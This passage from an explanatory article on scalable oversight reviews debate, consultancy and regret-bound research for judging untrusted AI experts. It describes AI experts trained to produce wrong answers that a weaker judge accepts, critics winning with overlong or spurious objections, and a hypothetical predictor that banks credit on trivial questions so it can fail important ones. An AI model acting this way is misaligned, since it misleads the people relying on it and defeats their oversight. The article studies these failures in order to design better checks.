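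| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

When the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate stayed about the same, so the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the programming tests, two consultants working independently did not close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit there did not come merely from more computing power.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time in consultancy, but 16–31% of the time in debate. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these conditions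 from general differences in ability, and they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

A further test supports the idea that the critic makes up for what the judge lacks. The researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model already acting as the expert. Consultancy's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while debate's stayed at about 0.83, so the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. Almost all of the original benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and a single critique did as well as a full debate and used less compute.

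In the pairings where debate worked, the judge scored within three points of the critic. If the critic was saying what it believed, this comes close to meeting the truthful-expert criterion. But a judge who simply copied an honest critic would score equally well. Pure copying is unlikely, because at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts in these pairings involved checking. That still doesn't show that the judge would catch a critic who had learned which false objections survive a check. Elasky and colleagues did no training, so their results concern critics who had never been rewarded for misleading this judge.

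### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the science-fiction experiments usually began close to even odds. But someone who consults an expert on a real question often already has a view, and may favour information that supports it, which is known as confirmation bias. Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this problem.

The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known topics, such as mirror life, each with ten subtopics. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts, and they assigned the sides. About half of the human judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The judges chose a statement, read the arguments, and chose again.

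Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among people who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since the researchers had assigned the sides evenly, the consultancy result suggests that a consultant who cared only about winning would have had no reason to prefer the truth. In debate, the truth won about 15 percentage points more often than the lie, which is a real but modest reward for honesty.

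Combining people's answers, with more weight on the more confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across two of the human experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A judge who is allowed to say "I don't know" could therefore use their confidence to decide when to answer.

AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, left several other models roughly unchanged, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost some accuracy after debates, and it fell significantly under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. With such a judge, rewarding the expert for agreeing with the judge's first opinion would favor the truth more than rewarding it for winning the argument.

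Carro and colleagues then instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate seemed to reinforce the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given a false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, accuracy among judges given a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions also asked judges to revise their view if the arguments were good enough, so some of these differences may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

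The expert was not much stronger than some of the AI judges, the researchers wrote the statements without checking them with specialists, and the debaters had no training against the judges. Even so, an expert who knew the answers and wanted to share them would presumably have scored close to 100%, about 40 points above the human result.

People may also trust an adviser too much because they know it is usually right. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The researchers told them it was usually, but not always, right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the second study, participants could check the model's answers online. They became more confident in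 those answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

In such a setting, the protocol should be compared with deference, which is the same as OpenTrust. Anyone who accepted every answer from that model would be right 75% of the time with no effort, so a protocol that gets people to 74% leaves them slightly worse off. The accuracy of deference, however, depends entirely on the model staying honest.

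*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the gain from using the model could come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This habit requires no skill at spotting a false argument, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

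### Experts who cooperate

Some of the highest figures come from protocols that assume the experts can be trusted. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked pairs of AI experts who disagreed to find the source of their disagreement and to change their minds if the other side's evidence was better. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither expert could concede. The questions came from difficult specialist tests, and the analysis includes only those where the experts began with different answers and at least one was right.

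Jiang and colleagues state that they assume experts who generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they expect a dishonest expert to defeat both protocols. In their mathematical model, the judge accepts almost any answer on which the experts agree, so accuracy depends mainly on the experts. This is a sensible way to use two honest experts. If the experts care only about their scores, however, the protocol resembles OpenTrust with two experts instead of one. When agreement earns a good score, they can agree on any answer, including a false one. The comparison therefore shows that cooperation can help honest experts correct each other, but it does not show whether the protocol would keep them honest.

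### Experts trained to win

None of the experiments so far in this section trained an expert against the judge that would score it. Kenton and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of mathematics problems, which comes closest to testing an expert that actually pursues its score. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the expert could gradually learn the judge's weaknesses.

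When the judge read the solutions without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. Someone who looked only at the reward would have seen steady improvement. A test at the start of training would also have missed the problem, because the damaging answers appeared only after some training.

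In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded with the share of votes that the solution did not win. The judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the small gain in peak accuracy. Without an answer key, no one would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy peaks and then declines could leave users with a worse model than it had produced earlier.

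The training signal was also stronger than the model's instructions. When the researchers prompted the model to behave in a misaligned way, training still increased its accuracy, and did so more with debate than without. This is better evidence about incentives than telling a model to play a liar, because the score changed what the expert did.

The debate-trained model scored 2.6 points below the strong ceiling, which here is the same model trained on the correct answers. It would therefore pass if ε were 5 and fail if ε were 2. These scores measure the accuracy of the expert's solutions, not the judge's verdicts. That is the right measure if people plan to use the trained model on its own afterwards.

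The experiment also shows how easily the incentive can go wrong. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in this sort of exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. They solved the problem here by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also prevented the critic from explaining subtler errors. They also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved during training while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

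The debaters may have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses partly because they learned more slowly. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solution writer. Slower learning is a less convincing explanation for the higher peak. The study covers only one pair of models and one kind of problem, with short final answers that a computer can check, and it used no human judges. It shows that debate can withstand some training against the judge, but longer training or a more capable expert might still make it fail.

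### A checklist for reading a result

The following questions apply to any report that a protocol makes a judge more accurate.

- Which baselines did the researchers use? The useful ones are the judge alone, a judge who accepts whatever the expert says, and an estimate of the truthful expert. If the only comparison is with random consultancy, the result doesn't show that the protocol is better than ordinary advice.
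- Who chose the expert's side? If the researchers assigned it evenly, accuracy above 50% means that the truth had an advantage. If the expert chose, look for separate figures for the cases where it was right and where it was wrong. An overall accuracy close to the expert's own may mean only that the judge went along with it.
- Did anyone optimise the expert against this judge? Telling a model to lie is a weaker test than selecting its most persuasive arguments, which is weaker again than training it on the judge's verdicts. For a training study, check whether accuracy kept rising along with the reward, and whether training continued long enough for them to separate.
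- Was the true answer available, and what did the researchers use it for? Using it to measure the result is harmless. If they also used it to assign sides, to give the judge feedback or to decide when to stop training, the protocol may do worse on questions where no one has the answer.

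## Bounding the total loss over many decisions

A judge who consults experts for years may care less about any single answer than about the total cost of relying on them. Regret measures that cost:

regret = value from following the truthful expert − value obtained under the protocol

If every decision is worth one unit, regret per decision equals the accuracy gap. In the invented example, the truthful expert makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and the judge makes 160. The judge's 60 extra errors lose 60 units, or 0.06 per decision, which matches the 6-point gap. Regret depends only on the net difference in errors, so a judge who fixes 20 of the expert's errors and adds 80 new ones has the same regret.

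The example's stakes are unequal, though, with ten decisions worth 1,000 units each and the rest worth one. Suppose the truthful expert gets all ten large decisions right, so its 100 errors lose 100 units in total. The judge's regret then depends on which 160 decisions the judge gets wrong.

| Where the judge's 160 errors fall | Total loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| All on small decisions | 160 | 60 |
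| Spread evenly over both kinds | about 1,758 | about 1,658 |
| On all ten large decisions and 150 small ones | 10,150 | 10,050 |

The judge is right 84% of the time in every row, but in the last row the judge loses 92% of the 10,990 units at stake. A judge working alone at 60% accuracy, with errors spread evenly, would lose about 4,400 units. A protocol that raises accuracy to 84% could therefore more than double the judge's losses. An expert who cares only about its score has no particular reason to fail on the large decisions unless they are also the hardest to check, because false answers to them would then earn good scores more often.

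Regret also measures how losses build up over time. With equal stakes, a permanent 6-point gap adds up to a loss of 60 units over 1,000 decisions and 60,000 over a million. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Researchers usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly. For example, regret equal to the square root of the number of decisions would be about 32 units after 1,000 decisions and 1,000 units after a million. The regret per decision would fall from 0.032 to 0.001. Researchers call a method with sublinear regret "no-regret", even though its total regret may never stop growing. In the long run, sublinear regret is a stricter standard than matching the truthful expert's accuracy to within a fixed tolerance, because the gap has to shrink towards zero.

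### The online guarantee

Online learning is the study of methods that make decisions one after another and learn from the results as they go. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano uses the field's standard guarantee to define what it means for an AI system to predict well. The designer picks a comparison class, which is a set of predictors, such as every strategy that a living human could carry out. The system meets the guarantee if, on any sequence of questions, its total score comes close to that of the best member of the class. The best member is the single predictor that, in hindsight, would have scored highest over the whole sequence.

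The more familiar alternative is a batch guarantee, which means that a system that has seen enough examples does well on new ones from the same source. Christiano considers this almost impossible to use rigorously, because the questions people ask after training normally differ from those in the training data. The online guarantee makes no assumption about where the questions come from, so it holds even if someone chooses them to cause trouble.

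How close the system can come to the best member of the class depends on what it learns after each decision. If it learns the correct answer to a prediction, it can work out how well every member would have done. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it. If the system learns only how its own choice turned out, it may have to try every candidate, and the same increase in class size could multiply the regret by a thousand.

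### Earning credit on trivial questions

Christiano also shows how a system could meet this guarantee and still be useless. Suppose a predictor does at least as well overall as any human strategy, but may otherwise behave as badly as possible. It is also very good at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it predicts that detail correctly, it gains one point over the human strategies. Whenever someone uses it for an important decision, it can give a completely wrong answer and lose one of those points. If it gains more points than there are important decisions, it can get all of those decisions wrong and still meet the guarantee.

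In the invented example, it needs only a small advantage to do this. Suppose each correct answer scores one point, and the best human strategy is for the judge to work alone, getting 60% of both kinds of decision right.

| | Small decisions right | Large decisions right | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 594 | 6 | 600 | 6,594 |
| Predictor | 610 | 0 | 610 | 610 |
| Judge who can consult the predictor | 610 | 6 | 616 | 6,610 |

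The predictor is less than two percentage points better than the judge on small decisions. This gives it the higher score even though it obtains less than a tenth of the value. Weighting each decision by its stakes would prevent this here, because all 990 small decisions together are worth less than one large one. But the designer would have to know the stakes in advance.

Christiano would fix this by enlarging the comparison class to include every strategy that a human could carry out while consulting the predictor. The last row of the table shows one such strategy, in which the judge uses the predictor for small decisions and ignores it on large ones. The predictor scores worse than this strategy, so it does not match the best member of the enlarged class.

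Whether the repair works still depends on how large a shortfall the guarantee allows. If it allows about the square root of the number of decisions, the predictor may fall about 32 points behind over 1,000 decisions, so it passes at six points behind the combination. Over 100,000 decisions in the same proportions, it would be 600 points behind with an allowance of about 316, and would fail. The larger class therefore protects important decisions only when there are enough of them.

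Christiano calls the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He thinks it shouldn't be necessary to defend against such unnatural behaviour. He also describes online guarantees in general as crude models that don't characterise an algorithm's performance very well, but he uses them because they allow precise discussion. He says he would welcome something better.

### Experts who want to be followed

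The comparison with the best adviser also becomes less useful if the advisers don't report what they believe. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want a high rating, as a polling company might. In its example, the rating system penalises each forecast by its distance from the outcome, which is 0 or 1. One expert thinks an event has a 49% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 0.49 has an expected penalty of 0.4998, while a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.49, so the expert reports 0. A second expert is certain the event will happen and reports 1. Their combined beliefs clearly favour the event, but the system receives opposite forecasts and has to break the tie arbitrarily.

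If the penalty is the square of the distance, each expert does best by reporting honestly. If the penalty is the distance itself, Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm's regret per decision approaches zero when measured against the experts' true beliefs. The best algorithm they give uses a different scoring rule to keep experts honest, and in the long run it loses at most about 2.62 times as much as the best expert.

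*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a more encouraging result for experts who want only to be selected as often as possible, now or later. The paper bounds *belief regret*, the system's total loss minus the best expert's loss, with the latter calculated from that expert's private beliefs. This is close to a formal version of regret against a truthful expert.

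Before each choice, the method goes back over every past round, picks one expert at random for each round, and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability that rises with the error in its forecast. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert's forecast affects only its own points, so honesty gives it the best chance of selection, provided the scoring rule favours honest forecasts and the expert treats the rounds as independent. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the belief regret is at most the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of experts. For ten experts, this bound is 100 units over 1,000 rounds (0.1 per decision) and 1,000 units over 100,000 rounds (0.01 per decision).

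This comes close to answering Ought's question for weather forecasts, whose outcomes are known the next day. But Komiyama and colleagues assume that the outcome becomes known after every round, and a patient considering eye surgery may have to wait years to learn the outcome.

Experts may also influence the person who scores them. Christiano therefore distinguishes a guarantee that a system does well by a fixed set of scores from a guarantee that also gives the system credit for changing how the user scores it. He thinks the first is typically easier to obtain and more useful for controlling AI. It is also safer for the judge, since an untrusted expert could achieve the second by manipulating the judge.

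### The low-stakes bound

Christiano later used regret to isolate an easier part of the alignment problem. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average performance over a long time counts. His goal is a total utility (value) within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve. The aligned model corresponds to the truthful expert. The symbols are defined below.

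- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the most that a single decision can change total utility, assuming that every later decision is an aligned one.
- k is the latency, meaning how many decisions pass before the developers can retrain the system on the results of a given one.
- O means that the bound leaves out a constant factor.

Dividing by T gives an allowed loss of ρk/√T per decision. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and we ignore the constant, the bound gives these figures.

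| Decisions (T) | Total loss allowed | Loss allowed per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because a decision can't lose more than 1 anyway. By the second row, the system has to capture most of the value. Guaranteeing a loss as small as the example's 6 points would take about 2.8 million decisions, or about 280 if the developers could retrain after every decision (k = 1).

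The invented example is not low-stakes. Its ten large decisions raise ρ to 1,000, so even if k is 1, the bound over 1,000 decisions is about 31,600 units, almost three times the total at stake. Without those ten decisions, ρ would be 1 and the bound would be about 31 units.

The bound also limits only the total loss, so it allows long runs of errors. In an online exchange with Christiano, a commenter asked whether a system whose losses so far were 1,000 below the limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the bound. Christiano agreed that it could, and said that a guaranteed good result would take 1,001 attempts. He also accepted that a system could do arbitrarily badly after deployment until its developers retrained it on its mistakes. This is tolerable when each mistake is small and retraining continues, which is why he restricts the goal to low stakes.

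### How much of the bound is proved

The argument for the bound starts by breaking total regret into the losses from individual decisions. Write y[t] for the system's output at step t and y*[t] for the aligned model's output. U[t](y) is the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and makes aligned decisions from then on. Then:

regret = sum over all t of (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

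To see why, suppose there are three decisions and an aligned model making all of them would earn 10 units. If the actual system makes the first decision and an aligned model makes the rest, the total is 9.5. If the actual system makes the first two, the total is 9.2, and if it makes all three, the total is still 9.2. The three decisions therefore lose 0.5, 0.3 and 0. When these losses are added, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving 10 − 9.2 = 0.8, which is the total regret. The same holds for any number of decisions.

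The remaining problem is to keep each of these losses small on average. Christiano proposes to train the system continually by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error. The method's regret grows with √T if the loss function is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the lowest point). Real AI systems differ from the proof's assumptions in several ways.

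| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Total regret is the sum of single-decision losses | Follows from the definition of U |
| Gradient descent has √T regret for convex losses and a fixed target | Proved |
| A latency above 1 makes no essential difference | Christiano works through only k = 1 |
| Neural networks behave similarly, although their losses are not convex | Informal argument |
| The target can be an aligned version of each successive model | Christiano expects similar methods to work |
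| Developers can compute U | Assumed for the argument, and false in practice |

Christiano argues that imperfect training of neural networks would hurt the aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone who proposes a way to align AI must already show that the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one. He thinks this is basically what the regret bound needs, and that the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

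Some theory supports part of this step. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic method can have vanishing regret per decision when losses are not convex. A randomised method can match the √T rate, but only if it has a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal model for any set of past losses. The proof therefore replaces convexity with the assumption that good models are easy to find, much as Christiano's argument does. The guarantee is also very weak for large models, because its bound on regret per decision scales with d^1.5/√T, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. Ignoring constants, this stays above 1 for a model with a million parameters until it has made 10^18 decisions. In practice, the case for neural networks rests on experience with training them.

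Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute U exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He would settle for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. This still leaves the original problem of supervising an expert who knows more than the judge. He warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could go very badly through thousands of small changes that no human understands.

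### Decisions that cannot be undone

The low-stakes bound assumes that the system can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates what happens when it cannot, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner with no other information cannot tell them apart without trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

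Some definitions of regret don't reflect the damage from this mistake, because they compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current position. In Hell, every action is equally bad, so a learner there has no further regret and counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by starting the learner and the policy it is compared with in the same place and letting each follow its own path. Christiano's U also includes the future value lost, so an irreversible mistake raises ρ in his bound. If a million decisions are worth one unit each and an early error ruins the rest, ρ is close to a million. With k at 1, the bound is about a billion units, or a thousand times the total value at stake.

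A small chance of such an error is enough to make regret linear. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked on "delegative" learning, in which an agent can hand a decision to an advisor when acting alone seems risky. A commenter objected that the advisor may choose a bad action with some small probability, so the agent could still fall into a trap. If the chance of falling into a trap at the start is 1%, the expected regret is about 10,000 units over a million decisions and 100,000 over ten million, or 0.01 per decision however long the agent runs.

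Kosoy agreed that this holds for one fixed policy. Her result uses a different policy for each planning horizon, so an agent that expects to run longer is more careful from the start. If the chance of a trap over T decisions were 1/√T, it would be 0.1% for a million decisions. The expected loss would be 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision, and the loss per decision would keep shrinking with longer horizons. The number of decisions the agent delegates grows only as T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 in a million if we ignore constants.

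The agent can eventually do much better than its advisor. In one of Kosoy's examples, the advisor often takes a suboptimal action and, acting alone, is guaranteed only slightly more than half the available value. The agent learns which action is best by watching the advisor's choices, and then obtains almost all of the value. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2019 version of the result requires an advisor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

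Kosoy's result covers only a finite number of situations. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, so the learner may never meet the same one twice. Their learner asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. Both its regret and its requests for help grow sublinearly, but progress can be very slow. If ten numbers are needed to describe a situation, the regret per decision after T decisions shrinks only as T^(−1/22). Ignoring constants, it is still about 0.53 after a million decisions.

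Both results rely on an advisor the learner can trust, which a judge with untrusted experts lacks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the advisor and lets the learner decline to act. This is enough for sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to start, and sublinear regret is impossible.

Kosoy has also suggested supplementing regret with a direct limit on harm. Her measure of "dangerousness" compares what happens if people run the AI with what happens if they follow a fairly safe baseline. Because the AI might do no immediate harm but destroy later opportunities, the comparison assumes that both cases switch to the best available policy after some chosen event. The limit is meant to hold even when the AI's model of its user is too simple for the regret bound to apply. Kosoy doubts whether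 the limit is achievable if the AI has to learn what its user wants through debate. The AI may be able to predict the user's answer to a question, but it can't be certain that no further rebuttal would change that answer.

### Why some answers must be checked

Every bound so far requires information about whether decisions were good. Without it, regret is linear even in very simple cases. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives an example with two possible answers and no feedback, and calls it "hopeless". Suppose a judge labels 1,000 emails as spam or not spam and never finds out which labels were right. Either all the emails are spam or none are. The judge's labels can't depend on which is the case, so in one of the two cases the judge will get at least 500 wrong on average. Always giving the right label would produce no errors, so the regret in that case is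 at least 500.

Expert advice does not solve this on its own. If two experts always disagree and the judge cannot assess their arguments, the judge sees the same thing whichever expert is honest. Adding more experts does not help if the dishonest ones may be in the majority.

Paying for some correct answers reduces regret. In a second example, the judge can say "don't know", pay a fee and learn whether the email was spam. Regret then grows as about the square root of the number of emails if the fee is at most half the loss from an error, and as the two-thirds power if the fee is higher. For a million emails, these rates give regret of about 1,000 and 10,000 units.

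The total loss also depends on when the judge receives the answer. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) compares checks that arrive after a decision with checks that arrive in time to change it. If a judge can check m of T decisions and learns nothing about the others, the regret, ignoring constants, is about T/√m when the checks come afterwards and about T²/m² when they come first, once m is at least T^(2/3). For a million decisions and 100,000 checks, that is a regret of about 3,200 when the checks come afterwards and 100 when they come first.

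| Share of decisions checked | Check after deciding | Check before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | about 4,500 | 400 |

The comparison is with the best single option in hindsight, such as always following the same expert. Russo and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) applies the idea to advisers who are honest only some of the time. In its simulation, ten evaluators score the actions of a learning system. Two are honest, five approve of everything, and three tell the truth in half of all situations and reverse their scores in the rest. Occasional random audits reveal whether an action was good. The system uses these audits to learn when to trust each evaluator, and weights their scores accordingly.

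With audits, the system's regret levelled off at around 100 units. In systems that simply combined the evaluators' scores, regret grew linearly with the number of decisions, and taking the median score was worse than the ordinary method. When audits covered less than about 1% of decisions, the system failed to learn which evaluators to trust. Performance improved steeply as coverage rose to about 5% and then changed little. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that checking about one decision in 20 is enough.

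That figure is specific to the simulation. The number of checked answers probably matters more than the percentage, since 5% of 5,000 decisions is 250 answers and 5% of a million is 50,000. The evaluators also followed fixed rules and did not try to mislead the system more effectively as it learned. A real untrusted expert might work out which decisions the judge was likely to audit and answer those honestly. The paper's mathematical bound includes a term that grows linearly if even the trusted evaluators are slightly biased. The paper's proof that audits are necessary also looks faulty, because the evaluators' scores are not identical in the two cases it treats as indistinguishable, but the email example establishes the basic point without that proof.

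In the invented example, auditing 5% of decisions would give the judge about 50 checked answers. If the protocol is right 84% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from those answers would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, too wide to tell whether the judge is doing worse than a truthful expert who is right 90% of the time. Random audits would also have a 60% chance of missing all ten large decisions. A judge who can recognise the large decisions should check those first. Getting the correct answers to all ten before acting would reduce the worst-case loss from 10,150 units to 160, if the judge's 160 errors then all fell on small decisions.

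Audits help only if the auditor knows the right answer. A mistaken auditor rewards the expert for making the same mistake. Christiano notes in *Online guarantees and AI control* that nobody can test for such mistakes when people can't tell their own answer from the correct one.

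## Deciding which questions the guarantee must cover

A limit on total loss allows errors on any particular question, so it gives little assurance to a judge with ten decisions that matter far more than the rest. That judge needs to know which questions the errors can fall on, and an accuracy figure, such as the 84% in the invented example, doesn't show this. The errors could come from chance within the protocol, from particular questions that the protocol always gets wrong, or from tricks that the experts have learned. Repeating the protocol reduces only the errors that come from chance.

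### What repetition can fix

Protocols often involve random choices, such as which part of an argument the judge will check. Suppose each run is right with probability 84% on every question, and the runs are independent. If the judge runs the protocol 11 times and goes with the majority answer, the chance of error falls from 16% to about 0.4%.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a general limit. If each of n independent runs is right with probability p, and p is above one half, then

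chance that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

When p is 2/3 and n is 101, the limit is just under 0.4%, and the exact chance is about 0.03%. A guarantee of the right answer with probability 2/3 on every question is therefore almost as good as a guarantee with probability 99%, except that it requires extra runs.

Suppose the protocol is always right on 840 of the 1,000 questions and always wrong on the other 160. Its accuracy is 84% whether we run it once or take the majority answer from 101 runs. Repetition can also lower accuracy on some questions while raising the average. If each run is right with probability 2/3 on 900 questions and 1/3 on the other 100, taking the majority of 101 runs raises average accuracy from 63% to about 90%. But on the other 100 questions, the chance of a right answer falls from 33% to almost zero.

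A judge's systematic mistakes have the same effect. A judge who prefers longer arguments will do so in every run, so the runs are not independent and the majority repeats the mistake. Theorems about debate usually leave this problem out. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any simple question, and, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they treat its answers as correct by definition. A proof that debate reaches the right answer on every question therefore shows only that it reaches the answer that follows from people's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

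Repetition also can't protect the judge from a better expert, because an expert who finds a false argument that works on this judge can use it in every run. Accuracy measured in an experiment applies to the experts who took part, but a guarantee for untrusted experts has to specify which strategies it covers.

### What an average leaves open

An average-case guarantee limits the share of errors over a stated distribution of questions. It also limits the errors within any group of those questions, but only loosely:

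error rate within a group ≤ overall error rate / group's share of all questions

The ten large decisions make up 1% of the questions in the invented example. A protocol that fails on at most 1% of questions could therefore fail on all ten. To guarantee that it fails on no more than one of them, the designer would need an overall error rate of at most 0.1%.

A worst-case guarantee with a 1% chance of error on each question also allows about ten errors in 1,000 decisions, but the errors fall at random. If the runs are independent, the judge has about a 10% chance of getting at least one of the ten large decisions wrong and practically no chance of getting all ten wrong. The guarantee also still holds if the questions change, whereas an average-case guarantee may not.

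An average-case guarantee is enough when the stakes are low. A designer who can identify the high-stakes decisions beforehand could also ask for a separate average over those alone. Otherwise, a judge who faces high-stakes decisions has good reason to want a worst-case guarantee. Whether anyone can provide one depends largely on how much the experts can compute.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

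The debate theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 covers every question in PSPACE and every strategy a dishonest debater could use. It relies on recursion. One debater, Alice, defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of these, and Alice splits that one in turn. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

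*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says a function returns the wrong value, Alice traces through it to defend it, and Bob disputes one call to an outside library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is in use.

The judge has little to check even when the argument is enormous. If Alice's claim rests on a computation of 2^50 steps (about a quadrillion), halving it 50 times leaves one step to check. But at each halving, Bob has to know which half contains the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* observes that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps. The guarantee covers a vast range of questions because it assumes experts far more powerful than any real ones.

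### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes showed that recursive debate can fail when the debaters are equally capable but have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that the honest debater knows the argument is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false. Alice still divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to identify it, and widely used encryption depends on that being hard.

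Bob can only guess which claim is false, so if one claim in ten is false at each of three levels, he will reach the flaw in about one of every 1,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say such arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them, so the problem is not confined to number theory.

A useful criterion for debate must therefore require that an honest expert can win without using much more computing power than a dishonest opponent. Doubly-efficient debate meets this requirement by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which restricts the questions it can handle.

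### Correct on average

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks one claim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She earns points if his later estimates, or the judge's verdict at the last level, show that he was wrong in the direction she named, and she earns more if his error was larger.

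In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that he doesn't know which. (A product of two primes could have factors in two ranges, but assuming one flaw keeps the arithmetic simple.) He gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true but is certain that they are not all true. Whichever claim Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice earns very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

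The drawback is that an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion survives small errors about the smaller claims. Otherwise, a dishonest Bob could defeat a sound argument by slightly lowering each of his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number ρ, unrelated to the ρ in Christiano's regret bound. If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. When the only available arguments are too fragile, even an honest Alice loses and the protocol rejects a true answer, which is safer than accepting a false one.

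The resulting guarantee is an average. With the theorem's error parameter at 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if both debaters play well enough. She could still get almost 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, including all ten large ones.

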